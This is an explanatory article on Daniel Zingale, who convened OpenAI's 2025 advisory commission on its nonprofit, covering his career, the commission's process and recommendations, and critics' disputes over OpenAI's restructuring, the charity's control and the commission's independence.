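# Daniel Zingale and the 2025 OpenAI Nonprofit Commission

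## Who Daniel Zingale is and how the commission worked

Daniel Zingale is a California public-affairs strategist and a former adviser to three governors. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named him convener of a temporary commission on the future of its nonprofit, the charity that oversees the company. OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure, and a coalition of California foundations, unions and community groups had just asked the state's Attorney General to intervene. Over the next three months Zingale and four advisors collected views from many of those groups and many others. In July they gave OpenAI's board a nonbinding report on what the charity should do with its money and influence. Zingale's place in the debate over OpenAI comes from convening the commission, signing its report and speaking for it to the press.

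### From AIDS advocacy to the governor's office

Zingale came to state government from national advocacy in Washington. The Advocate (2003) listed three of his earlier jobs: managing director of government relations at the American Psychological Association; public policy director of the Human Rights Campaign, a gay and lesbian civil rights organization; and executive director of AIDS Action from 1997 to 1999. *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 3.5.24* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) dates the AIDS Action job to 1996–1997, but that end date is too early. Zingale testified to a House appropriations subcommittee in April 1999 as head of the AIDS Action Council, which represented more than 3,200 community-based AIDS service providers (Zingale, 1999, *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Daniel Zingale*).

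In July 2000, Zingale became the first director of California's Department of Managed Health Care. Governor Gray Davis, a Democrat, had signed the law creating the agency the year before, and it took over the regulation of managed care from the Department of Corporations on July 1, according to a contemporary entry on the agency, *Department of Managed Health Care*. In January 2003, Davis promoted Zingale to cabinet secretary, a post that oversees all the state's agencies and departments. The Advocate called him the highest-ranking gay man ever to serve in a California governor's administration.

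Most of the following career details come from the governor's office. Zingale sat on the Agricultural Labor Relations Board from 2003 to 2005, then worked for Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, as a senior adviser and as chief of staff to Schwarzenegger's wife, Maria Shriver. CHEAC's *Newsom Names Zingale, Others to Key Administration Posts* notes that his work there included health reform, particularly a proposed requirement that individuals carry health coverage. He left for The California Endowment, a large health foundation, where he was a senior vice president until 2019. The governor's office says he started there in 2010, but 2009 seems right because California Healthline's *Zingale To Leave Governor's Office for Health Foundation* reported on a Monday, December 1, that he would leave in January, and that date fell on a Monday in 2008. Sacramento Advocates' *Daniel Zingale,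 Strategic Advisor* credits him with launching two of the foundation's campaigns, "Health for All" and "Schools Not Prisons", on behalf of undocumented and incarcerated Californians.

Newsom, a Democrat, brought him back into government as senior adviser for strategy and communications from 2019 to 2020. Newsom also put him on the Delta Stewardship Council, a seven-member state body that deals with water supply and the ecosystem of California's Delta. Zingale has served there since 2020, and his current term runs to February 2028. Since 2022 he has also been a part-time strategic adviser to the firm Sacramento Advocates. He held both roles when OpenAI appointed him, and OpenAI mentioned them in its announcement.

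These jobs gave Zingale long experience with California's government, foundations and advocacy groups, but none of them concerned AI. The California Endowment, a foundation where he had worked, had by then signed the petition against OpenAI's plans.

### A charity that controls a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The lab raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion, so they created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could take profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. In November 2023 the board used its control to remove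 the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would no longer be in charge. It would exchange its existing interest for shares and hire a staff to pursue projects in areas such as health care, education and science. The shares would make it very rich. The charity had reported $23 million in assets for 2023, while investors were valuing the company at $300 billion by the spring of 2025.

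OpenAI could not do this on its own authority. State Attorneys General can make charities use their assets for their stated purpose, and two of them had a say, as Fortune explained in April 2025. Rob Bonta of California oversees charities that operate in his state, and Delaware's Attorney General had a role because the charity is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI had to finish by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment round. On April 9 the coalition petitioned Bonta. *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, published by the San Francisco Foundation, which also signed, lists The California Endowment, the Omidyar Network, several unions and the civic group LatinoProsperity among the coalition's members.

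OpenAI gave way on the central point on May 5, when it announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that the nonprofit would control the for-profit arm and be a large shareholder in it. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. Major decisions, such as a sale or a change of mission, would also need the nonprofit's consent.

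There is little reason to think the commission caused this change. Its advisors had been in place for only 20 days by then. Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, credited "civic leaders" and talks with the two Attorneys General, and Altman mentioned the commission only as a group he would consult on the details and whose recommendations he was waiting for. So the commission did most of its listening after OpenAI had settled the largest question about the charity. Other questions were still open, including the size of the charity's stake, which OpenAI had not yet announced in July.

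### Ninety days and four advisors

OpenAI announced the commission on April 2 without naming anyone. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *New commission to provide insight as OpenAI builds the world's best-equipped nonprofit* that its board had directed the company to gather a small group of experts to help its philanthropy understand the most pressing problems nonprofits face. The group would report within 90 days, and the board would consider the findings "well before the end of 2025".

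The names followed on April 15, when OpenAI (2025), in *OpenAI announces nonprofit commission advisors*, introduced Zingale as convener along with four advisors:

- Dolores Huerta, who had just turned 95, co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962 and later started a foundation that trains community organizers.
- Monica Lozano was publisher and editor of *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the United States, and more recently ran the College Futures Foundation, which works to widen access to college.
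- Robert Ross, who trained in medicine, led The California Endowment for more than two decades, including the whole of Zingale's time there.
- Jack Oliver is an attorney and longtime Republican fundraiser who had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, an advocacy group against poverty and disease.

OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how it had chosen the commission's members. It asked them to advise the board on a "transparent community engagement process", bring together ideas from people working in health, science, education and public services, and submit findings by the deadline. All of this was about philanthropy. OpenAI did not ask the commission who should control the company or what the charity's share of it was worth, but the commission addressed both questions.

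Zingale described the job in similar terms the next day in an Associated Press interview, which AM 590 The Answer carried under the headline *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. He said the group wanted to put "the power of AI in the hands of everyday people" and of the community organizations that serve them. He also said that AI might bring a renaissance or a dark age, and that he wanted these people to determine which.

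The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) delivered its report, *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, on July 16, 92 days after OpenAI named the advisors. Zingale and the four advisors signed it. Calvin Kia Abbasi, the principal writer, and Serena Kirk, who handled community outreach, also contributed.

### How the commission took input

As one of its first steps, the commission wrote to a broad list of organizations to ask how the nonprofit could do the most good in areas like health and education. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the list included all the petitioners. The commission also took comments online. The campaign group Ekō asked its members to write in, and its *Tell the OpenAI Commission* supplied talking points, including that OpenAI planned "to put investors before the company's charitable mission".

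It also held seven listening sessions, each with community groups from one region or sector. Quotations in the report come from sessions in the Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles, Southern California and the rural north of the state, and from one with the Interfaith Leadership Council. Most of these places are outside the technology industry's main centers. The commission published no transcripts or attendance figures, so readers cannot tell how typical the quoted remarks were of what people said.

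Commissioners and their staff also talked privately with what they called "topically germane acquaintances, colleagues, and organizations". They left these contacts off the published list but offered to provide the names on request. The commission took these conversations into account in its report without saying how much weight it gave them, which makes this part of the process the hardest to assess from outside.

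The commission also met people inside OpenAI. It wrote that the company gave it "unfettered access to their most senior AI researchers", and that it had initiated every such contact itself, on its own terms. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a July story that Newsday carried, that the commission decided early on to have no dealings with Altman, to protect its independence. The commission did quote Altman in its report.

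### What people told the commission

Zingale said in the same interview that many participants liked OpenAI's stated mission but felt uninformed about how the company was pursuing it. They knew something important was happening, and wanted to understand AI better and to learn "where are the important choices being made and who's making them?"

The quotations in the report support his account, and some are much sharper. One participant, James Francis, complained that "Our stories are being scraped from us and sold back to us." Someone at the rural north session asked whether a share of the money from data mining could go to the people whose data it was, or to the nonprofit. The point made in Southern California was that OpenAI should help communities govern how it distributes money, and that paying them for their time would not be enough. Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project, which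 trains young people of color in technology, objected to the stance of hoping that OpenAI would listen. OpenAI's lawyers had named his organization to Bonta as an existing partner.

Others made practical requests. Dwight Bonds, of an association of African American school superintendents, wanted training for new jobs, especially at institutions short of money. Hugo Morales of Radio Bilingüe suggested using AI to preserve native languages and teach them to young people. Activists, educators and labor leaders in the Inland Empire discussed how AI might help students move from school into careers.

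To its credit, the commission also reported doubts about the exercise itself. One shared concern was that consultation tends to come "after decisions are made", which was fair in this case because the May 5 decision had already been made. The commission also acknowledged that some communities were skeptical of its own process, given their long experience of researchers who took what they needed and left.

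### Who took part, and who the 7 million are

The commission reported engaging with more than 500 individuals and 100 organizations, and said that "these institutions represent over 7 million Americans". The 7 million are the people the participating organizations represent, presumably including groups such as a union's members or a college district's students, rather than people the commission consulted. The commission did not show how it reached the total or how it counted people who belong to two of the organizations.

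The report's appendix has roughly 150 entries and is labeled non-exhaustive. Several names appear twice, including the San Francisco Labor Council and the Inland Empire Community Foundation, and a few entries are individuals, such as a professor at Howard University, but the count of 100 organizations still looks sound. The list ranges from food banks and farmworker groups to Bank of America, and it is overwhelmingly Californian. The commission acknowledged this, explaining that it had begun "where our roots run deepest".

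The list of participating organizations includes many of OpenAI's opponents. At least eight had signed the April petition, among them the San Francisco Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, PICO California and LatinoProsperity. The list also includes Ekō and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI asking the court to block the restructuring (Encode, 2024). Other participants, such as the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project, are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An entry on the list means only that an organization took part; LatinoProsperity's chief executive, Orson Aguilar, had dismissed the commission in April as "a calculated distraction".

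Some of the other listed organizations have ties to the commissioners. Huerta co-founded the United Farm Workers and founded the Dolores Huerta Foundation, and both are listed, as are the union's medical and pension plans. Lozano had run the College Futures Foundation. Ross had led The California Endowment, where Zingale had been a senior executive, but the Endowment had also signed the petition, which places it among the critics too. These few entries, out of about 150, don't account for the breadth of the list. They may account for a larger share of the 7 million figure, since a union or a statewide foundation can claim to represent many people, but the commission gave no breakdown by organization.

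## What the commission recommended and how Zingale explained it

In its 35-page report, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit argued that OpenAI's charity should share not only money but also influence over AI. The commission thought AI was becoming infrastructure for other systems and would increasingly determine how knowledge spreads, what labor is worth and how much say people have over their lives. It therefore considered AI too consequential for private companies or any other single sector to govern alone.

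The commission said AI could follow the industrial revolution, which it described as promising prosperity but deepening inequality and speeding up an environmental crisis, or it could bring a renaissance, a word Zingale had already used in the April interview carried by AM 590 The Answer. The commission thought the outcome would depend on who designs the institutions around AI, so it wanted the people most exposed to the risks to help shape the technology from the start. It considered OpenAI's nonprofit well placed to arrange this because it could both fund and build things and was answerable to two state Attorneys General.

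Much of this argument rests on promises OpenAI had already made. The commission invoked OpenAI's statement in its published Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and its promise there to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the commission also attributed several lines to the Charter that are not in it, citing page numbers as high as 18 even though the Charter is a short web page. One of those lines, that "broad bounds set by society" should determine how AI behaves, would have helped its case a good deal. The commission may have been quoting another OpenAI document, but it did not identify one.

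### Three priorities

The commission wanted the nonprofit to close gaps in economic opportunity, treat AI literacy as a civic skill and practice philanthropy that is accountable to communities.

On the economy, the commission proposed directing money to workers, caregivers and communities likely to lose out from AI, and trying new economic arrangements as well as retraining. One example was an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation has displaced workers. The commission did not define the term or suggest an amount, but an AI dividend usually means regular payments to people from the wealth AI creates. The commission also proposed data trusts run by residents. A data trust holds a community's data and decides who may use it and on what terms. The trusts were the commission's nearest answer to the person in the rural north who had asked about sharing the money from data mining.

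The commission ranked understanding AI alongside voting and free speech, arguing that people cannot take part in public life if they cannot interpret the systems that shape it. It suggested paying artists, educators and faith leaders to explain AI in accessible language, and using schools and libraries as places to learn about it. In its cover letter, the commission also asked that people be able to influence AI's design.

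Communities told the commission that grant applicants "perform worthiness" while funders manage their own risk. The commission wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to make long-term commitments instead and give communities a say in how it spends. It also suggested a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would use their AI skills in the field.

The commission broke these aims down into ten strategic priorities, from community organizing to the environment. Some of its examples are concrete, including AI apprenticeships in unions, software that warns tenants of a likely eviction and helps them find legal aid, and public parks kept free of AI. Others are much vaguer, such as investing in "narrative infrastructure", which seems to mean media that build a sense of community.

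### A charter, a fair valuation and an independent board

The commission made ten recommendations to OpenAI's board, in three groups. The first group concerns the nonprofit's mandate and is the most relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's structure.

In Recommendation 1, the commission proposed that the board adopt a binding mission and values charter. The charter would cover grants, hiring and "platform design", so it would also affect OpenAI's products. Elsewhere, the commission listed principles for any social media or content platform OpenAI might build, including accurate information, openness about how the platform promotes and moderates content, and users' right to dissent.

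The commission's opening chapter, "A Charter for Human-Centered AI", states ideals but has no clauses that a board could apply to a decision, so the board could not simply adopt it as the charter. The commission also did not explain what would make the charter binding. A board resolution would be weak, because a later board could repeal it. An amendment to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation would be stronger, since the Attorneys General could enforce it.

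Recommendation 2 concerns investment and ownership. The commission wanted the nonprofit to invest in things like community-owned data systems, and it asked for "fair valuation" of the assets the nonprofit receives or governs. A great deal of money depended on the valuation because the nonprofit was to swap its existing interest in the for-profit arm for shares. If OpenAI undervalued that interest, the nonprofit would get too few shares and have less to spend for as long as it held them.

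The commission also made an argument that does not depend on charity law. It wrote that AI's value came from "collective human data, labor, and culture", which suggests the public has a claim on the proceeds because it helped create them. But the commission did not propose an appraiser, a valuation method or a minimum stake. OpenAI had said in May that independent financial advisors would support the size of the stake, and the commission did not address whether that was enough.

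The commission's third recommendation was independent governance and legal accountability. Directors would owe their highest loyalty to the public mission, and the nonprofit would have strong conflict-of-interest rules and report publicly on its progress. The commission wanted the for-profit arm to guarantee the nonprofit's funding "in perpetuity". OpenAI would also accept continuing oversight by the Attorneys General and treat it as a strength.

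A charity that relies on a company for its income has a reason to want that company to make money. Conflict-of-interest rules could ease this tension, but the commission left out the details that would matter most: how many directors should be independent of the company, whether the same person could sit on both boards, and who should choose the nonprofit's directors.

### Money for the "People sector"

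The next four recommendations are mainly about spending. The commission used "People sector" to mean community organizing, labor, faith, cultural and other civic groups, which it regarded as infrastructure that democracy needs.

Recommendation 4 calls for sustained investment in line with the strategic priorities, and in education, health care, housing, and transportation, water and energy systems. The commission did not rank these, so the board would have to choose among them.

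The emergency fund in recommendation 5 is more urgent. The commission wrote that over the past year communities had lost philanthropic support for youth organizing, local media, housing and labor partnerships. It wanted the nonprofit to launch a fund quickly to keep such work going, and suggested that the money could also support community health, climate work and scientific research. The nonprofit would run the fund and design it with community partners, avoiding slow grant cycles and opaque reviews. The commission did not say how to balance the time needed to design the fund with partners against the need for speed.

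The commission called the fund a "critical stopgap" rather than a substitute for deeper change. It asked for a "substantial" commitment without giving a figure. The nonprofit had reported few assets, so a large fund would have needed new money from the company.

Recommendation 6 would fund AI education, with tools that teachers, organizers, artists and clergy help to develop. Recommendation 7 would change how the nonprofit makes grants. The nonprofit would give long-term funding, reward grantees for cooperating and have its own staff spend part of their time working in community organizations. Grantmaking staff would also have term limits, to prevent entrenchment and to open these jobs to people from the communities the nonprofit serves. The commission did not suggest a term length. It also did not discuss the obvious drawback that staff who leave take their knowledge and relationships with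 them, even though it wanted long-term partnerships with local groups.

### Feedback and dissent

The last recommendations are about how the nonprofit should operate. Recommendation 8 would make it a "civic platform" that combines grants to established groups with open calls for new ideas and investments in media and digital infrastructure. This overlaps a good deal with the earlier recommendations. Recommendation 9 would have it keep money and staff in reserve for sudden events, such as a viral disinformation campaign. Unlike the emergency fund, this reserve would be permanent.

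In Recommendation 10, the commission called for community accountability, with the nonprofit setting up regular channels for feedback and documenting how public input changed what it did. The commission thought people should be able to trace the effect of their input, or find out why it had none. It suggested public dashboards of grants, annual reports that admit missteps, and published criteria for choosing grantees. It wanted the nonprofit to offer redress as well as explanations, and to build "mechanisms for dissent" into its design. It wanted the nonprofit's staff and leadership to include organizers and people from hard-hit communities.

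The commission's model was the American Federation of Teachers, a union that had partnered with OpenAI and others on AI training and guidelines for schools. The union had insisted that teachers have a say in how companies build the tools, rather than only receive them.

The Associated Press, in the July story that Newsday carried, described the goal as an organization "accessible to and governed by everyday people". That is a fair account of the aspiration, but the commission did not propose giving communities a vote or a fixed number of board seats, so the board could go ahead despite their objections. The commission also did not specify in recommendation 10 when consultation must happen, even though one of its guiding principles was to involve affected people before anyone draws up the plans, and participants had complained that consultation usually comes too late.

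The commission also thought AI could help the nonprofit listen, for example by summarizing what people said at meetings. It also made the odd suggestion of using AI to measure "shifts in identity formation and ideological movement over time". Participants had warned about surveillance, and the commission did not explain what these measurements would be for. It did require that communities help govern any such tools.

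### Safety

Safety is the seventh of the ten strategic priorities. The commission wrote that AI systems pose "profound risks to individuals, institutions, and democracy itself". It wanted the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and testing by trusted outsiders who try to make the systems fail. Labor groups, human rights groups and technology ethicists could take part in the testing. The commission also wanted OpenAI to be transparent about how it evaluates its tools, and wanted the nonprofit to resist "commercial pressure to under-respond to harm".

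None of the ten recommendations is about safety. In Recommendation 4, the commission told the nonprofit to follow the strategic priorities, which include safety, but its summary of them there left safety out. The summary did mention "ethical deployment", which covers some of the same ground. In the cover letter, the commission urged an "unwavering commitment to safety and accountability".

The commission was mostly concerned with harms to people's rights, livelihoods and communities. It wrote that the risk went beyond misalignment, meaning AI that does not act as its makers intend, to AI's power to amplify existing inequality and disconnection. It did not discuss OpenAI's Charter commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, or propose letting the nonprofit delay a dangerous model. Without that power, it is hard to see how the nonprofit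 would resist commercial pressure to release one.

### What Zingale told the Associated Press

In the July interview that Newsday carried, Zingale said AI was "too important to entrust to any one sector", including government. He said the nonprofit model "allows for what we call a common sector" in which people can participate democratically.

The commission used the term "common sector" only near the end of its report, to describe a civic arena in which people govern AI's benefits and burdens together and public values shape private innovation. It did not say who would belong to this arena, how they would make decisions or what power they would have over companies. Zingale tied the idea more closely to the nonprofit form. This makes some sense, because a charity must serve a public purpose, but charitable status does not oblige a board to give the public a say in its decisions.

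He also said the commission had specifically recommended funding theater, art and health to show that OpenAI should devote some resources to "human to human activities". Theater is less prominent in the report than this implies. The commission mentioned it once, when it credited Huerta with the view that community music, theater and cultural education can help heal fear and division. Arts funding is one of the strategic priorities but, like safety, has no recommendation of its own. Still, Zingale's explanation makes sense of some of the stranger proposals, such as the AI-free parks and meeting places without algorithms.

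Zingale said the proposal to require a human head of the nonprofit was serious and "a sign of the times". The commission reasoned that "non-sentient agents" should not hold the moral authority to steward public benefit. This would be one of the easiest recommendations to adopt and check. The nonprofit could still use AI for most of the work below that position, including helping to choose grantees.

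There is no known interview, talk or article by Zingale about the report after July 2025. As of July 2026, the page of stories about him at KSAT, a Texas television station, listed only the Associated Press articles of April and July 2025. One station's page is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with this. All five members signed the report and Abbasi was its principal writer, so it is unclear which of its ideas began with Zingale.

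### Did the commission call for nonprofit control?

The commission called for an independent nonprofit with guaranteed funding and continuing oversight by the Attorneys General, and it repeatedly referred to "the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI". In its ten recommendations, it did not call for the nonprofit to keep control of the company or explain what control would involve. The Associated Press opened its story by summarizing the commission's message as being that a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI, which goes slightly further than anything the commission wrote. The story's headline, as listed by KSAT, is closer to the text: the advisory board "calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight".

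The wire story's opening is a reasonable inference from the commission's argument, since a charity without power over the company could hardly keep private interests from governing AI. The commission might also have had good reason not to spell this out. OpenAI had already announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, and Altman wrote in the same announcement that the commission's ideas would focus on the nonprofit's work in areas like health, education, public services and science.

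### How far the text binds OpenAI

OpenAI was free to ignore the commission's advice. In OpenAI's statement on the report, the board thanked the commission for its "extensive work and engagement" but did not adopt any of the recommendations. Precise recommendations would still have given outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct.

The commission's language is often tentative. It subtitled the chapter of recommendations "What May Happen Now" and described many of its ideas as things the nonprofit "could" or "may" do. The recommendations more often use "should" and sometimes "must", but even the firm ones tend to lack detail. The commission did not name a sum of money, an ownership share or a formula for choosing the board. It had an excuse for omitting a dollar figure, since OpenAI had not announced the size of the charity's stake, but it could have proposed a minimum percentage.

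The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI that October has firmer terms. For instance, it lets the nonprofit's board remove the corporation's directors and decide whether to ever give up the shares that carry this power.

The commission's proposals for a new charter, term limits, a human head and annual public reports are specific enough to check. Those on the emergency fund, fair valuation and independence are vague enough that OpenAI could do very little and still claim to have followed them.

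## The dispute over the commission's purpose and independence

### OpenAI's case for the commission

OpenAI presented the commission as a way to spend a lot of money well. In its April 15 announcement, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an OpenAI director who had run the Gates Foundation, said the commission would keep the company's philanthropy "grounded in real-world insight". She added that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", replying to people who thought the restructuring would sideline it. Ross, one of the advisors, hoped AI might help with problems that had held communities back for years.

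In *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, Goldman (2025) reported on April 17 that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had made a more practical case on LinkedIn. Lehane wrote that the charity would invest more in communities as the company grew in value, and would give nonprofits powerful AI tools. The tools, he wrote, would reduce what nonprofits spend on overhead and staff, so more of their donors' money could go to their work. Goldman wondered whether the nonprofits would end up buying those tools from OpenAI.

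The critics objected that OpenAI had asked for advice on the wrong subject, though they mostly accepted that a charity about to become very wealthy could use help with grantmaking.

### "A calculated PR stunt"

Orson Aguilar, the LatinoProsperity chief executive who helped lead the coalition behind the April petition, was the commission's most persistent critic. Before OpenAI named the advisors, he told journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, that the commission reminded him of 2008, when banks that had helped cause the crash offered to teach everyone else financial literacy. After April 15 he called it "a calculated PR stunt" to distract people from OpenAI moving charitable assets into private hands. He wanted to know whether the nonprofit was truly independent and what its holdings were worth.

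Aguilar also thought OpenAI had created the commission in reaction to his coalition's campaign. The coalition had been urging Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate since January, and OpenAI announced the commission on April 2. The coalition's petition came a week later, so it can't have been the cause. In a May 15 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers came close to conceding that the commission was a response to critics. They wrote that the company had created it and stepped up its contact with nonprofits to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors", by which they mainly meant Elon Musk.

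Aguilar's question about asset values still applied after OpenAI decided on May 5 to keep the nonprofit in control. The lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners' demand for a valuation assumed a change of control that would not happen. This is a weak answer, because OpenAI could still give the nonprofit too few shares even if the nonprofit kept control. In July the commission partly sided with Aguilar by asking for a fair valuation, which counts against the view that the commission was a distraction.

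His question about independence also remained unresolved. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete in April that OpenAI had defined an independent director as one without equity in the company. She said financial interests in its suppliers and customers also matter under the law. Obsolete found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, had founded an AI startup that was an OpenAI customer, though he had promised to recuse himself where he had a conflict. OpenAI's lawyers replied in May that most of the board was independent and that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The commission asked for robust rules but did not discuss any director's investments.

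Aguilar continued to criticize OpenAI after the report. In a press release for an August 2025 open letter to the company, Encode AI quoted him as co-chair of the coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI. He said OpenAI was "operating behind closed doors" and that the public deserved "a seat at the table", much as the commission had recommended a month earlier.

### Control and the original purpose

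Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, joined eleven other former employees in April in a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. He told Obsolete that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control of the for-profit arm, and that the commission's announcement "does not address that question in any way". The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* made the same objection that month, arguing that control of OpenAI's most advanced systems mattered more than how much charity it did. Both were right about the announcement, since OpenAI had asked the commission only about philanthropy.

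Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Michael Dorff, who directs an institute for business law and policy, made a legal argument in the same Obsolete article. Chan Loui said the commission confirmed that OpenAI wanted to turn the nonprofit into "a typical corporate foundation". She said such a foundation could do a lot of good, but OpenAI would be abandoning the charity's original purpose, or at least stretching it a long way. OpenAI would have to go to court to change that purpose. Dorff said it would then face the steep burden of showing that the old mission was no longer viable, and he had seen nothing close to a justification. He thought using AI for charitable work was commendable but irrelevant to whether the nonprofit could give up its mission.

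Dorff also doubted that any amount of money would leave the nonprofit better placed to pursue its mission than control of the leading AI company. An unnamed former employee made the same point by imagining a charity that exists to make sure nuclear technology benefits humanity and has a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asking at what price it should sell.

The former employee concluded that fair market value was "just the wrong question". Aguilar's coalition disagreed, having put a lot of weight on getting the charity a proper price. The commission was closer to the coalition, since it recommended a fair valuation but did not list nonprofit control among its ten recommendations. The analogy assumes that the charity could use its control when it mattered. OpenAI's board tried to do so in November 2023 by removing Altman, but he returned within days.

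On May 5, OpenAI reversed its plan for the nonprofit to sell control, so Markov's objection no longer applied as he had stated it, and the UCLA argument lost most of its force. Later in May, Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* set out a narrower objection that still applied, about how much the nonprofit's remaining control would be worth. The operating agreement of the existing for-profit arm put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission. The finance chief of SoftBank, which was leading OpenAI's investment round, said of the reversal that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed".

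Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, a separate group opposing the restructuring, welcomed the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the corporation's directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" it had before. He may have underrated that power. Directors who can lose their seats at any time, for any reason, have a strong incentive to strike the balance the nonprofit wants. But the incentive only works if the nonprofit's board is willing to disagree with the company, which is why Aguilar's question about the board's independence matters. The commission did not discuss the change in directors' duties. Critics were still raising the issue of control a year later, when Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called for federal securities regulators to get involved.

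The commission did share Chan Loui's dislike of the ordinary corporate foundation. It wanted the nonprofit to behave less like a conventional funder. It wrote that the nonprofit had to act as a covenant, or binding promise, for people to remember it as "more than a concession".

### California, timing and expertise

OpenAI had said it particularly wanted to hear from groups in California. The former employee who raised the Manhattan Project called this "pandering" and said it felt like "a bribe to California", reasoning that most nonprofits don't care about AI safety, so a promise of money for science and education might quiet groups likely to resist the restructuring. If OpenAI intended this, it did not quiet Aguilar. The focus on California could also be innocent, since OpenAI is based there and most of the commission's members had spent their careers in the state. But OpenAI's lawyers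 used that focus when they told Bonta, an elected California official, that the commission would help the nonprofit benefit "the citizens of California and beyond".

Goldman's main concern was timing. She pointed out that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval and that a high-profile commission could help strengthen its credibility. Lehane had promised that the board would use the commission's input well before the end of 2025, OpenAI's deadline for restructuring. The criticism still applied after the May reversal and the report, because Bonta did not reach his agreement with OpenAI until October. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, though, since a company about to give its charity a large block of shares would have had reason to seek advice then anyway.

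Obsolete also observed in April that the advisors had "no clear experience in AI governance". This hardly mattered for advice on grantmaking, and Ross had run a large foundation. But the commission went on to advise on governance and safety, and its failure to address how the nonprofit could hold back a dangerous model reflects that lack of experience. The commission consulted OpenAI's senior researchers, but they worked for the company that the nonprofit was supposed to oversee.

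The campaign group Ekō tried to persuade the commission instead of dismissing it. It invited supporters to email Zingale, Huerta, Oliver or Lozano and ask them to use their "leverage" to put OpenAI back on track. It suggested that supporters warn them that Altman could not be trusted and ask the commission to prioritize board oversight over philanthropy. Ekō's campaign page is undated, but it probably dates from after the May 5 announcement because it includes a complaint that Altman had removed the cap on investors' profits. Ekō got part of what it wanted. The commission put the nonprofit's mandate and governance first among its recommendations but gave much more space to philanthropy.

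### Was the commission free to say what it thought?

Aguilar asked in April how a commission could be independent inside "an organization with significant commercial pressures". OpenAI had appointed the members and set their task and deadline. OpenAI's board, which was not a neutral judge, called both the commission and its findings "independent" in its July statement on the report.

Zingale's best-known answer, from the July interview that Newsday carried, is that the commission avoided Altman. This would have spared the members direct pressure from the chief executive, but it was a partial safeguard because Altman also sat on the board that would receive the report, and the commission spent what it called "considerable time" with other people at OpenAI. The commission also claimed to have initiated every engagement. Outsiders can't check this, and even if it is true, the meetings could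 still have shaped the members' views.

The members came away with a favorable view of the company. In its cover letter, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit told the board that "we trust the commitment to your mission runs deep", and cited its time with OpenAI's researchers as the reason. Near the end of the report, it wrote, "We cannot improve on what OpenAI believes." Markov, a former OpenAI employee, had sworn in April that the mission was a facade. The commission did not mention such testimony from former employees.

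Still, much of the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI controlled it. The commission printed participants' harsh remarks, admitted that some communities distrusted its process, and wanted the Attorneys General to keep watch over the nonprofit. It also called for an independently written public report card, a year later, on how well OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises. It showed little interest in Lehane's idea of saving money on staff, and wanted OpenAI to pay for organizers, artists, and other people doing work that AI could not replace. There is no public evidence that OpenAI edited the report or told the commission what to conclude. The members may have held back out of courtesy or because OpenAI had given them a narrow task, but neither would mean that they were following OpenAI's instructions.

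It is unclear who paid for the work. OpenAI did not mention pay when it announced the advisors, and the commission did not disclose in its report whether Zingale, the advisors or the two staff contributors were paid, or by whom. It would have been normal for OpenAI to pay them, and the lack of a record is not evidence of a conflict of interest. But the commission asked OpenAI's nonprofit for strong conflict-of-interest rules, and could have set an example with a one-sentence disclosure of its own. The Associated Press included one at the end of its April story, carried by AM 590 The Answer, stating that it has a deal giving OpenAI access to part of its text archive.

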